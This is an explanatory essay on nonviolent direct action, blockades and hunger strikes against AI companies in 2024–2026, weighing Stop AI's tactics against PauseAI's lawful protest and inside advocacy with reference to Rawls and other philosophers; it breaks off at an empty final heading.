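# Nonviolent direct action and civil disobedience as tools of AI governance

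## What civil disobedience is and how it could affect AI policy

Civil disobedience is deliberate, open and nonviolent law-breaking meant to change a law, policy or practice. The American civil rights movement and opponents of nuclear power both used it, and since 2024 a small number of people have used it against companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). These activists fear that AI more capable than people will escape human control, which could lead to human extinction. Others who share this fear hold legal marches and sign petitions, and some think any street protest makes matters worse.

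Several of these kinds of protest came together in San Francisco on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, began trading on the stock market. More than 100 people rallied outside its headquarters, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). Some worried about a financial bubble, and many wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI), which means AI systems designing or training better AI systems. Anthropic says on its website that RSI is not inevitable but could "come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". The crowd included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had publicly resigned from Anthropic in September.

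Around noon, by the account of The San Francisco Focal's *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026), dozens of demonstrators sat down or stood in the doorway. Private guards failed to talk them into leaving. By 2:30 p.m. Pho (2026), in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, had seen at least four people in handcuffs for blocking the lobby doors, one of whom officers dragged away while the remaining crowd chanted. A police lieutenant told Pho that the four would get a ticket and a court date and then go free. The police did not confirm the charges, so the four stand accused of an offence and no more than that. (Police in New York also arrested at least four people that day, at the Nasdaq exchange. That was a separate protest, and its organisers, as Wilkins (2026), in *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO*, reported, worried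 mainly about what a crash in AI shares would do to ordinary people's pensions.)

The people who held signs and listened to speeches on Howard Street were taking part in *lawful protest*, which covers marches, rallies, vigils and petitions that stay within the law. Those in the doorway took *nonviolent direct action*, which means interfering with the thing opposed without hurting or threatening anyone, whether or not doing so breaks the law. One of them, Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, used the phrase to explain what they were doing. Their action was also a *blockade* because they physically obstructed access to a site. Anyone who openly stayed in the doorway to change what Anthropic or the government does, knowing that staying broke the law, committed *civil disobedience*.

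Blockades and civil disobedience overlap, but an action can be one without being the other. A farmer who parks a tractor across a private track to keep a data-centre contractor out has set up a blockade but may not have broken any law. Someone who openly refuses to pay a tax because part of it funds military AI is committing civil disobedience without blocking anything.

### The groups

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024, and Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* ranks it as the most radical of the protest groups. Stop AI describes itself as a "non-violent civil resistance organization" and wants governments to permanently ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it means smarter-than-human AI. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, campaigns for an international halt to training the most powerful systems until developers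 can show that those systems are safe. Its American counterpart, PauseAI US, is run separately, and both groups keep to lawful protest. Ban RSI, the campaign to ban recursive self-improvement, organised the November rally and has called another for 7 December at the State Capitol in Sacramento.

Kirchner and Reichstadter met through PauseAI and set up Stop AI because PauseAI does not allow direct action, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026). Reichstadter was one of the four people arrested on 19 November. News reports identify him as Stop AI's co-founder, but UnHerd reports that he left the group in August 2025 after internal disputes, while keeping his ties to it. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* calls Stop AI "loosely organized", which seems about right, since it is not always clear who acts for the group.

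The newest campaign has the narrowest demand. Ban RSI's preferred rule would stop large AI companies from using any AI more powerful than today's to help with AI research, ideally under an international treaty. More powerful models would need safeguards against such use, even inside the company that made them, and testers would check the safeguards by trying to break them. Research that makes AI safer without making it more powerful could continue. The organisers accept that AI already helps to build AI, and they aim to keep research from going faster than it does now. They would rather have a full, coordinated pause, but describe their proposal as an easier first step.

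### Rawls's definition and a wider one

Most discussions of civil disobedience start from the American philosopher John Rawls. In the passage published as *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, he defines it as a "public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political" breach of the law, which people usually commit to change a law or government policy. Rawls says that people who act this way address the majority's sense of justice and declare that, in their considered opinion, society is not respecting the principles on which free and equal people cooperate.

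"Conscientious" rules out breaking the law for private gain. "Public" is stricter than it sounds, since Rawls wanted people to act "openly with fair notice", a phrase that Mandle and Reidy (2015), in *Civil disobedience*, quote from *A Theory of Justice*. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), a post by a Stop AI organiser, gave such notice for one of the group's early actions by announcing the date, hour and gate of a planned sit-in at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. On Rawls's account, people who disobey are also willing to accept the legal consequences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* (2007), accepting them shows that they remain faithful to the rule of law.

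People can commit civil disobedience by breaking a law other than the one they object to. No law orders citizens to build superintelligence, so AI protesters break rules about trespass or obstruction instead. Rawls allowed for this kind of indirect disobedience. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* gives the example of Black Lives Matter activists, who cannot directly disobey police brutality.

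The 19 November blockade fits Rawls's definition awkwardly in two ways. First, Rawls had laws and government policies in mind, whereas the people in the doorway were obstructing a company. In *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)*, Raemon (2026), a participant, described the rally's main request as a government ban on RSI "and/or" a voluntary stop by the companies. Read strictly, Rawls's definition would exclude a blockade whose only aim was the voluntary stop. Second, the definition requires an appeal to justice, and much of what protesters say about AI concerns danger. A warning of danger is not in itself a complaint of injustice, but it becomes one with the added premise that a company wrongs people when it exposes them to a risk of death without their consent. Coxon's charge that AI leaders are "gambling with our lives" contains that premise.

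The philosopher Kimberley Brownlee offers a wider definition in *Conscience and Conviction* (2012). She defines civil disobedience as a deliberate breach of law, committed out of sincere and steady conviction, to communicate condemnation of a law or policy to an audience that can do something about it. The breach must be restrained but need not be strictly nonviolent. Those who commit it don't have to give warning or appeal to a conception of justice that the majority already shares. Neither definition settles whether a given act is morally justified.

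### Three hard cases

Suppose that activists cut through the fence of a half-built data centre in daylight, wait beside the hole and give the police their names. They have acted publicly and from conscience, but whether they have acted nonviolently depends on whether damaging property counts as violence. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls objects to acts likely to injure people because they do not work as a way of addressing fellow citizens. That objection has much less force when nobody could get hurt. Roberts (2023), in *John Rawls & Civil Disobedience*, sets out the argument that violence against property, at least, is often justifiable. Other critics, summarised by EBSCO, remove nonviolence from the definition and treat it as a choice of tactics or as one factor in judging whether a protest was justified. On Brownlee's account, the activists' act is probably civil disobedience because they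 showed restraint.

Real cases tend to be milder. KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial* reported that members of Stop AI chained the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters shut in February 2025. Chaining a door blocks its use without necessarily damaging it, but it also affects anyone inside. Rawls thought that interfering with other people's civil liberties tends to obscure the message of a disobedient act. By that standard, a blockade may be a harder case than breaking a padlock on an empty building site.

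A hunger strike raises the opposite problem because it is ordinarily legal. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that Elliot Callender, 22, stopped eating outside Anthropic's headquarters four days after the rally and was on day ten on 2 December. The demands include an end to RSI at Anthropic and spending at least 80% of the company's "cash and revenue" on lobbying for a treaty (Davis, 2026, *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*). TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) notes that Callender listed eight conditions and promised to eat again if any one of them were met. Without a breach of law, this is not civil disobedience on either definition. It is not obviously nonviolent direct action either, because a person fasting on the pavement obstructs nothing and risks only their own health.

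Some people nevertheless regard hunger strikes as coercive. Persuasion gives the other side a reason to think differently, while a hunger strike threatens a death for which the public may blame whoever refused the demand. Callender has been frank about this pressure. *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026) quotes Callender as saying, "It would be bad press for Anthropic if I had to go 40+ days". The best-known complaint of this kind comes from B. R. Ambedkar, the leader of India's untouchables. In 1932 he gave up their separate electorates while Gandhi was fasting against them, and he later condemned the fast as coercion of a helpless people. Defenders of hunger strikes reply that a striker threatens nobody else and that a company remains free to say no. The strength of that reply depends on how free the other side really is to refuse,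 and Anthropic is far less vulnerable than Ambedkar was.

The two definitions differ most clearly on covert online disruption. Suppose an anonymous group makes an AI company's chatbot unreachable for an afternoon and then posts a statement of its reasons. Rawls would not count this as civil disobedience, because the group gave no notice and has not come forward to face the law. Brownlee's definition allows some secrecy, since people sometimes cannot act without it and can still communicate openly if they take responsibility soon afterwards. An unsigned statement explains the group's reasons, but it does not identify who was responsible. The group would also have trouble showing that it had hurt no one, because people who take a service offline cannot see who needs it, as people blocking a doorway can. They could not tell, for example, whether a clinic was relying on the chatbot.

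### From protest to policy

In a study of social movements, the political scientist Felix Kolb distinguishes five mechanisms by which protest can change policy: disruption, the courts, public opinion, access to political institutions and international politics. The examples that follow are invented.

On the *disruption route*, protest makes the status quo hard enough to maintain that those in power concede. Suppose fifty people block the only road to a data-centre construction site every morning for two months. The contractor pays idle crews, the AI company misses the date on which it had promised computing power to its customers, and the state spends heavily on police overtime. To end the blockade, the governor backs a law that requires outside inspection of large training runs. The governor prefers the law to another two months of disruption, though nobody has changed their mind about AI.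 The disruption also has to affect someone who can make the concession. If only the company had suffered, and it could have absorbed the loss, the governor would have had little reason to act.

Outsiders can easily misjudge what a protest costs a company. The San Francisco Focal reported that Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17, a fall of about 13%. Protesters sat in the company's doorway for about two and a half hours that day, but the coincidence is not evidence that the protest caused the fall.

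The *court route* works through litigation, delay and legal rulings. For example, a residents' association might sue a county for approving a data centre without properly studying its water use, and a judge might suspend the permit for eighteen months. The residents might be more worried about recursive self-improvement (RSI), but no statute they could sue under mentions it. The suspension would still raise the developer's interest payments and give the state legislature a session in which to pass a bill on AI research. Protest could contribute early on if the residents met one another and found their lawyer at a rally.

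Protest takes the *public-opinion route* when it changes what voters think, or what politicians believe voters think. For example, a sit-in might lead the local news two weeks before a primary election, the share of voters who name AI as a top concern might rise from 4% to 9%, and a candidate who had no position on RSI might promise to ban it. Even if the polls don't move, a senator who sees a crowd outside the office might wrongly conclude that voters care more than they used to, and change position as a result.

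Actual protests usually aim at more than one of these. In its press release for the October 2024 sit-in, Stop AI relied on disruption alone, claiming that a small group could "very easily" stop AGI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. The organiser who posted the release was more cautious, writing in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* that the blockade is a way to make trouble for OpenAI while drawing public attention, and that stopping AI development needs many other communities to join in. Ban RSI explains its November rally almost entirely as a way to draw attention. Its organisers did not want discussion on the day of the share sale to be only about profit.

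Much of Raemon's post is addressed to Anthropic's own employees. In Raemon's view, they need a very strong reason to keep doing their ordinary jobs instead of arguing with their leadership or urging politicians to pass laws that would stop every company from pursuing recursive self-improvement (RSI). Here a protester was trying to prompt *inside advocacy*, which means seeking change through staff, officials and experts, and which people often treat as the alternative to protest.

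## The case for blockades, sit-ins and hunger strikes

People who block AI companies' doors believe, as many inside advocates do, that AI may kill everyone. They think this belief ought to change how people behave. *Why aren't we engaging in direct action*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a website for people trying to work out how to do the most good), makes this point. It quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects that building superhuman AI in anything like present conditions will most likely kill everyone on Earth, and asks why people who agree are not picketing, striking and occupying offices, as climate activists do.

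Written out as an argument, the case has four premises:

- AI poses a grave danger, and the danger is near.
- Petitions, elections and inside advocacy are too slow to deal with it, or the companies have captured them.
- Nonviolent obstruction can help.
- The costs of obstruction are in proportion to the danger.

An opponent needs to defeat only one of them.

### Stop AI's blockades of OpenAI

Between September 2024 and February 2025, members of Stop AI blocked the entrances of OpenAI's San Francisco offices several times. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* sets out the plan for the sit-in of 21 October 2024. The activists would sit at the gate until the police arrested them, return as soon as they were released, and repeat this until a court held them in jail to await trial. At trial they would plead necessity, the defence that breaking a law prevented a greater harm. The organiser hoped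 that an acquittal would leave the group free to keep blocking the doors.

These protests were small, and the people taking part risked arrest and conviction. Police arrested Wynd Kaufmyn, a former City College of San Francisco professor, at the blockade of 22 February 2025, and a jury later convicted her, as Gazetteer SF reported. OpenAI went on building more powerful models. It could not have met most of Stop AI's demands, which were addressed to governments. In its published proposal, the group asks governments to shut down all work on general-purpose AI, destroy every model at or above the level of GPT-4 (OpenAI's leading model of 2023) and break up the companies that make such models.

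### How grave and how near

Stop AI makes a much stronger claim about the danger than the argument needs. Its October 2024 press release put the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would cause human extinction above 99%, arguing that nobody can prove an AGI will stay safe for ever. The organiser who posted the release conceded that this was a "reasoning leap" and tried to fill the gap by arguing that machines can operate in temperatures and chemicals that would kill people, and that components that get copied more often will become more common, whatever their designers intended. On this argument, machines will eventually reshape the world to suit machines, and no control system can catch every error along the way.

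One commenter replied that semiconductor factories are highly automated and do not accumulate failures until everyone inside is dead, because people and machines notice errors and fix them. The comparison isn't perfect, since people can still switch a factory off, but it shows that even if failures are certain to happen, they won't necessarily kill everyone. Another commenter wished the group would drop the 99% figure, because even the group's natural supporters in PauseAI would have to disagree with it.

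*The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relies on a 2021 survey of 44 researchers who work on reducing existential risk from AI. Their median estimate of that risk was 32.5%, and the answers ranged from 2% to 98%. People who choose this work are more likely than most to think the risk is high, so the median is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe. But the argument also works with a far lower estimate, because even a 2% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths.

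The claim that AGI is near used to be harder to defend. Stop AI warned in 2024 that AGI could arrive that year, which its own organiser thought made no sense. The group falls back on the argument that if activists act now and AGI takes another five years, they have lost little, whereas if they wait and it comes next year, nobody will be able to turn it off. That reasoning works equally well every year, so it can't show that this year is special.

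The better evidence is recent and comes from the companies. According to Davis, Anthropic stated in its share-sale filing that its technology had passed a threshold that calls for precautions against recursive self-improvement. In June, according to TechSpot, the company had said that Claude could run a well-defined experiment as well as a skilled researcher, although people were still better at choosing which experiments to run. Some advocates of faster AI development called Anthropic disingenuous about safety after the filing, but protesters can now quote its prospectus, which they could not do in 2024.

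### Whether ordinary channels have failed

*The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement* describes a pattern familiar from climate politics. Researchers warn of a danger, supporters organise, companies that profit from the technology push back, and the warnings go unheeded, so some campaigners turn to direct action. More than 1,000 technology leaders and experts signed an open letter in March 2023 asking for a pause, but the companies carried on. In September 2024, the month the blockades began, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. Kaufmyn blames corporate power more broadly, telling UnHerd that the problem exists because "we have corporations running the world".

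Rawls would have asked whether the activists had first appealed to the majority in good faith by normal means and failed. He did not require protesters to try every legal avenue, and he allowed that an extreme case might excuse them from trying any. By that test Stop AI moved fast, blocking doors in the year it was founded, eighteen months after the open letter. Ordinary politics has since produced a weaker AI safety law, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The activists are also still appealing to politicians. Callender, the hunger striker, has asked Californians to phone Newsom's office and press for a special legislative session on RSI. Kaufmyn said after her conviction that Stop AI was turning towards City Hall because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies".

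Defenders of disobedience can answer that whether it is a last resort depends on how much time is left. A campaign that expects to win through lawful channels in ten years can rely on them if the harm is twenty years away, but not if it is two years away. The complaint about slow channels therefore depends heavily on the claim that the danger is near. Someone who expects recursive self-improvement in the 2040s could accept the rest of the argument and still think it too early for a blockade.

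### What obstruction could achieve

*Why aren't we engaging in direct action* argues that disruption by activists brings publicity and moral outrage, which force companies and governments to think about something they had been ignoring. The idea comes from Martin Luther King Jr., who wrote that direct action creates enough tension to make a community confront an issue. The post also suggests that AI companies are easier targets than fossil-fuel companies because there are fewer of them and they may have less power, although the point about power has become less plausible since Anthropic's record share sale.

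Stop AI cites research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who found that movements very often brought down governments when 3.5% of the population actively joined peaceful protests. In the United States, that would be about 12 million people, while the November rally at Anthropic drew more than 100. Chenoweth studied campaigns to topple rulers or end occupations, and the threshold for a movement that wants a law passed isn't obvious. Stop AI's other precedent is Just Stop Oil, a British group that blocked roads. Stop AI credits the group with ending new oil and gas licences in the UK, but the Labour Party had promised to end them before it won the 2024 election, and the roadblocks may have had little to do with that promise.

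A commenter on the forum post raised a subtler objection, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that a blockade of OpenAI would do harm, and that 20 people independently consider staging one. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it would help, there is about an 88% chance that at least one will go ahead. When anyone can act alone, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group. The commenter feared that a blockade would leave the group facing engineers hostile to safety work, a polarised public and a popular image of killer robots. People considering a blockade should therefore consult widely and take others' conclusions seriously.

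The same reasoning applies to AI companies, though. If any of several companies could build a dangerous system, the one most optimistic about the risk decides for everyone. Consulting inside advocates about a protest also helps less if they share a bias, and they have jobs and reputations that street protest could damage. Neither point shows that blockades work. That depends partly on the empirical question of whether disruption reduces public support for a movement.

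### Proportion and penalties

A sit-in does little harm to a company. Staff use another door or work from home, the police spend an afternoon on it, and the protesters bear most of the remaining burden. Stop AI's proposal dismisses even that burden, on the ground that criminal records won't matter "if we're all dead".

A chance of preventing extinction, however small, justifies an afternoon's inconvenience only if the blockade is more likely to help than to harm. Suppose it has a one-in-a-million chance of bringing about a ban and a two-in-a-million chance of dissuading lawmakers from passing one. The enormous stakes then count against the blockade, because they magnify the harm as well as the benefit.

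The policy the protesters want also has drawbacks. Stop AI would eventually limit the training of any neural network to 10¹² calculations. By a rough estimate, that is enough to train a small program to read handwritten digits. (Stop AI compares the limit to the power of IBM's Watson computer, but this confuses a total number of calculations with a number per second.) The group accepts that enforcing the limit quickly might make infrastructure collapse, but says extinction would be worse. Ban RSI's narrower demand is much easier to defend as proportionate.

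Many people also worry that if the threat of extinction justifies a sit-in, it could justify much worse, and the tactics listed in *Why aren't we engaging in direct action* go as far as sabotaging computing hardware. Stop AI promises never to turn violent, citing Chenoweth's finding that nonviolent campaigns succeed about twice as often as violent ones. This practical reason may not restrain someone who stops believing the statistic. A speaker at the group's vigil in late 2025 gave a better reason, praying for the people who work at AI companies and saying that "their lives are sacred and important too". Activists who endangered those workers would be doing what they object to in AI companies, which is putting people at risk without their consent.

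Stop AI's willingness to be arrested fits Rawls's condition that people who disobey the law accept the penalty. Pleading necessity fits too, since a defendant who argues that defense in court has submitted to the court's judgment. The group's plan to return to the gate after every arrest is harder to reconcile with Rawls, because it aims to make the law unenforceable there.

### A disputed estimate in a democracy

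Reichstadter's complaint is about rights as well as danger. He said in an interview, reported in Wilkins's *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*, that "none of these companies have a right to do what they're doing" because they were knowingly endangering his life, his family's and everyone else's. People impose risks on one another without asking, for instance by driving, and most of us accept this because the risk is small, nearly everyone benefits and the law sets limits. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who testified at Kaufmyn's trial, does not see AI as an ordinary risk of this kind. He has accused governments of letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth".

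Rawls offers the activists only limited support. He wanted to restrict civil disobedience to substantial and clear injustices, above all violations of basic liberties such as the right to vote. He thought people should usually leave economic policy to ordinary politics, because it is often hard to tell whether such a policy is unjust. Estimates of AI risk range from 2% to 98%, so the risk looks more like a disputed economic question than a clear injustice such as a ban on voting.

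The democratic objection builds on this uncertainty. Citizens disagree about AI, and elections and legislatures exist to settle disagreements. A few dozen people who forced AI development to stop would be putting their own estimate of the risk in place of everyone else's.

Stop AI replies that the public is on its side, citing a 2023 poll in which 63% of Americans said regulators should actively prevent superintelligent AI. Its organiser gave the poll less weight, noting that clicking on an answer commits people to very little. A better reply is that the companies are also a minority acting on a disputed estimate. They are far more powerful than the protesters, and no electorate approved the risk they are taking. A sit-in that police clear the same day also doesn't impose a policy on anyone.

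A good defence of the blockades that have happened so far is that they were too weak to override a democratic decision, but blockades that weak have to work mainly by changing minds. A blockade strong enough to stop AI development by itself, which Stop AI has said a small group could achieve, would need a justification that holds even if most voters disagree.

The philosopher Candice Delmas goes further than Rawls in *A Duty to Resist* (2018). She argues that the usual reasons for obeying the law, such as fairness and the duty to help people in peril, can also oblige people to resist injustice, sometimes by breaking the law. She also defends some covert and otherwise uncivil acts that Rawls's account leaves out. The duty to help people in peril seems to fit AI best, and Reichstadter appeals to something like it when he writes that people with everything at stake "cannot stand by". However,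 a duty to rescue requires acts with a fair chance of rescuing someone, so it can't justify a blockade that would achieve nothing. It also leaves open how to help, so someone who spends every evening writing to legislators may be doing as much of their duty as someone who goes to jail.

### The hunger strikes

Before he took up AI, Reichstadter spent two weeks in 2022 on hunger strike over climate change outside the offices of the mayor of Miami-Dade County. On 1 September 2025 he began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters and called on its management, directors and employees to stop at once and repair the harm they had done. He said in a statement quoted by Futurism that AI was already inflicting "serious harm on our society" and threatened to do more. He also delivered a letter to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He took only vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days,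 and UnHerd reports that the company did not respond.

Days after Reichstadter began, Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI safety researcher, started a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters. His demand was easier to meet. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported that he asked DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to promise publicly that the company would halt development if other companies did the same. DeepMind did not respond either, and the London strike ended before Reichstadter's did. In September 2026, Reichstadter began another hunger strike at City Hall.

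Callender's strike at Anthropic began on 23 November 2026. TechSpot lists the eight conditions, any one of which would end it:

- Anthropic puts a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products.
- Anthropic stops all its work on AI and spends at least four-fifths of its money on pressing for a treaty between two countries.
- Countries ratify a treaty that halts further AI research, development and training.
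- California or the federal government uses executive powers to halt RSI within the country.
- Callender finds a better use of the time, such as work on improving human cognition.
- Someone produces a credible new framework for understanding how agents make decisions.
- Civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours.
- Callender's health falls below limits set in advance.

A second protester, Sky Parker, joined for a planned four-day fast. On Thanksgiving, several supporters sat with Callender around a table of empty plates. Anthropic did not immediately respond when Davis asked for comment. Pho reported on 2 December, the tenth day, that Callender was still on strike.

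A hunger strike has two main purposes. The first is to show that the striker is sincere. Posting online that AI will kill everyone takes little effort, but few people would go without food for a month to say so unless they believed it. The strike is therefore good evidence that the striker is sincere, but very weak evidence that the striker is right. The second purpose is to put moral pressure on the target, through guilt or fear of public blame.

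Some people who share the strikers' fears think these strikes could achieve neither purpose. They argue that a company won't abandon its main business because one person is fasting outside. They also expect the strikes to reach mostly people who already agree, some of whom may copy them and hurt themselves. Others in the same community reply that people who confidently dismiss protest often claim more than the evidence supports, though they admit that findings about mass marches may not apply to one person fasting.

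The record so far supports the sceptics more on pressure than on attention. Neither company is known to have conceded anything, but Business Insider and The Verge covered the 2025 hunger strikes, so news of them reached beyond people who already agreed. The worry that others will copy the strikers also has some basis, since Reichstadter's fast inspired Trazzi's.

Callender tries to get around the problem of pressure by including a condition that Anthropic could easily meet. Anthropic could add a warning to its products without giving up any research, and its prospectus already warns investors of much the same danger. But giving in would show other activists that hunger strikes work, and Callender has said that OpenAI would be next. The health limits are plainly sensible, but they also weaken the pressure, because Anthropic can expect Callender to stop before the worst happens.

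## The case for lawful protest only, and the case against protest

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, shares the fear that motivated Stop AI's founders, but she expelled them from her group because they wanted to break the law. She wants "democratic change through democratic means" (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). Some people who are just as worried would abandon street protest altogether. Others think that slowing AI would itself cause deaths.

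### How PauseAI expects to win

PauseAI's strategy targets politicians who already partly agree with it. In February 2026 the group held a conference at the European Parliament, where one member, Saskia Bricmont, said she shared its position but asked for more public support. Da Rui and Fournes, who is PauseAI's chief executive, report this in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. They argue that experts have already made a good case to politicians, who do nothing because no voters reward them for acting. PauseAI therefore wants to organise voters whom politicians can "see and count", and who will remember the issue at the next election.

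Part of the argument is that a legislator who takes on the AI industry before anyone else will bear the blame alone if it proves to be a mistake. Someone who picks an empty restaurant for a date takes a similar risk, because if the food is bad, there is no crowd to share the blame. PauseAI hopes to bring enough others along that the legislator isn't alone.

Da Rui and Fournes think a treaty to halt training would require public support, agreement among experts and other elites, political will in several major powers, a technical plan for enforcement, and people ready to act when an opportunity comes. PauseAI leaves the expert consensus and the technical plan to other organisations. It expects the opportunity to come from a *trigger event*, an accident or scandal that quickly changes how the public sees a technology, and thinks only a movement built beforehand could take advantage of one.

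PauseAI's *Theory of Change* also describes a shortcut through the chip supply chain. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips used to train AI, TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from ASML, so a halt at any one of these companies would stop the supply of new chips. This would hamper AI developers, but they could keep training with the chips they already own.

Bricmont's remark is weak evidence for the whole strategy, because politicians who want to end a meeting politely often say they would need to hear from more voters. But the strategy is easy to test, and PauseAI has started doing so. Its supporters can email their representatives in under a minute using a tool called Activoice, and a campaign by twelve national groups produced thousands of emails in fourteen countries.

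### Why PauseAI stays within the law

Everyone who joins a PauseAI protest promises to obey the law, avoid verbal and physical aggression, and follow police instructions that don't conflict with their rights or safety. Sitting down in Anthropic's doorway on 19 November, even peacefully, would have broken that promise.

PauseAI's reasons for protesting only within the law are mostly strategic. Da Rui and Fournes borrow a scheme from the activist Bill Moyer, who thought that a movement needs ordinary citizens, reformers inside institutions, organisers who win over the majority, and rebels who force an issue onto the agenda. PauseAI has chosen the role of organiser. It marches to show how many people care and how serious they are, and it thinks it would lose credibility if it looked like a group of rebels. Unlawful tactics such as chaining doors shut may also put off people who would happily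 write to a legislator.

On this view, law-breaking by others could still be useful, and the two authors say the movement needs radical activists too. But they fear that a violent or illegal faction could become attached to PauseAI's name. They say the damage would be "catastrophic" unless PauseAI quickly disowned the faction, and they refuse to ally with anyone they expect to foster violence.

That reasoning puts a sit-in and a firebomb in the same category of risk. It is unclear whether the public also sees them that way. If it doesn't, much of the strategic case for strict legality fails. Elmore's appeal to democratic means would still hold, because it doesn't depend on how the public reacts. An absolute rule also limits what a group can do in places where protest itself is illegal. PauseAI wants to expand in Asia, but in Singapore even one person holding up a placard for a cause needs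 a police permit.

Michaël Trazzi, the DeepMind hunger striker, had been to a short PauseAI protest and found it too easy to ignore. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, he says that activists pressure a company by coming every day and "actually being annoying". That may be true of companies, but PauseAI is mainly trying to change what is politically feasible for politicians, and it isn't obvious that annoying a company's staff would do that.

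### Growth and the marches of 2026

A handful of people came to PauseAI's first protest, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels in May 2023. By mid-2026 the organisation had more than fifteen national groups and was receiving about 200 volunteer applications a month. It had done this on less than $600,000 since its founding. Its French group had more than 100 paying members, and its German group had briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag.

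PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people on a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta on 28 February 2026, and called it the largest AI-focused protest ever. The marchers asked the companies' chief executives to publicly support a pause. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer who marched that day wrote that there were "thousands" of people. PauseAI's figure is more believable, since organisers have little reason to undercount their own march.

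On 11 July, hundreds of people walked from OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter, 2026, *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*). But only about two dozen people came to a rally in the city on 17 September (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*), though holding it on a Thursday morning probably reduced turnout. In London that month, campaigners took an Anthropic researcher's warning to Downing Street. The researcher had put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% (IBTimes UK, 2026, *'10% Chance of Extinction'*).

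PauseAI described a rally on 21 November as its largest yet, with around 1,000 people, a figure that appears in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). The article also reports that hundreds marched through London on 5 December. Extinction Rebellion, a climate group best known for blocking roads, organised the December march with a newer group, Pull The Plug. The police had reported no arrests by mid-afternoon.

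These crowds are small by the standards of mass politics. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes a scenario in which protests keep doubling in size every seven months until a million people march on Westminster and the prime minister agrees to open negotiations for a global pause. Growing from 300 people to a million would take nearly twelve doublings, or until about the end of 2032. Starting from November's 1,000 would bring that date forward by only a few months. A commenter pointed out that some forecasters expect AI to outperform top human experts by February 2029, when protests growing at the same rate would draw about 10,000 people. If those forecasts are roughly right, steady growth is too slow, and PauseAI has to hope for a trigger event.

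### Working from the inside

For years, most people who worried about AI risk avoided protest and instead took jobs at AI companies, in government and at think tanks. Transformer credits this approach with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the UK's AI Security Institute and parts of the EU's AI Act. Safety researchers inside the companies also won substantial computing power for their work. Defenders of inside advocacy say that a technical problem needs detailed expert advice, little of which fits on a protest sign.

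Anton Leicht, a researcher and writer, thinks a mass movement would be counterproductive. He expects simplistic slogans to take over the movement and "muddy the policy conversation", and he worries that protesters who look like crackpots will damage the reputation of more careful organisations. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, fears that passionate people with a poor understanding of the problem would overwhelm an alliance with broader anti-AI groups. For example, he says the two sides disagree about the facts of data centres' water use.

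Some support for this worry comes from within PauseAI. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on da Rui and Fournes's post, estimated that about half the people who join care much less about extinction than about other grievances. The December march also covered a wide range of complaints. In Pull The Plug's *Let People Control AI*, the organisers list misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage, and call for regulation and democratic oversight.

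Fournes treats this variety as a strength. In a speech quoted in Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*, he told the February marchers that people with very different concerns had all reached the same conclusion, "slow down". Cathy Rogers, a consultant who has studied social movements for Social Change Lab, thinks many technical people underestimate what the public can understand. The alliance should hold while everyone wants the same thing, but it will come under strain when a government offers something only some of them want. An illustrator, for example, might be satisfied with a new copyright law that did nothing to restrict the training of dangerous systems.

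The best reply to inside advocates is that their victories did not last. President Trump rescinded Biden's AI order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its AI Act. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that supports pro-AI candidates, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million, over 160 times what PauseAI spent in its first three years. An official who privately favours strict testing of AI models has a much better chance of defending a testing requirement if thousands of voters would notice its repeal. So inside advocates may need outside pressure even if they don't want to be associated with it.

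In *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, Elmore suspects a less respectable motive than strategy. She accuses people in effective altruism of being afraid to oppose AI companies because they would lose "legitimacy" and their place among a technical elite. This may well be true of some of them, but their advice could still be right.

### Pressure and understanding

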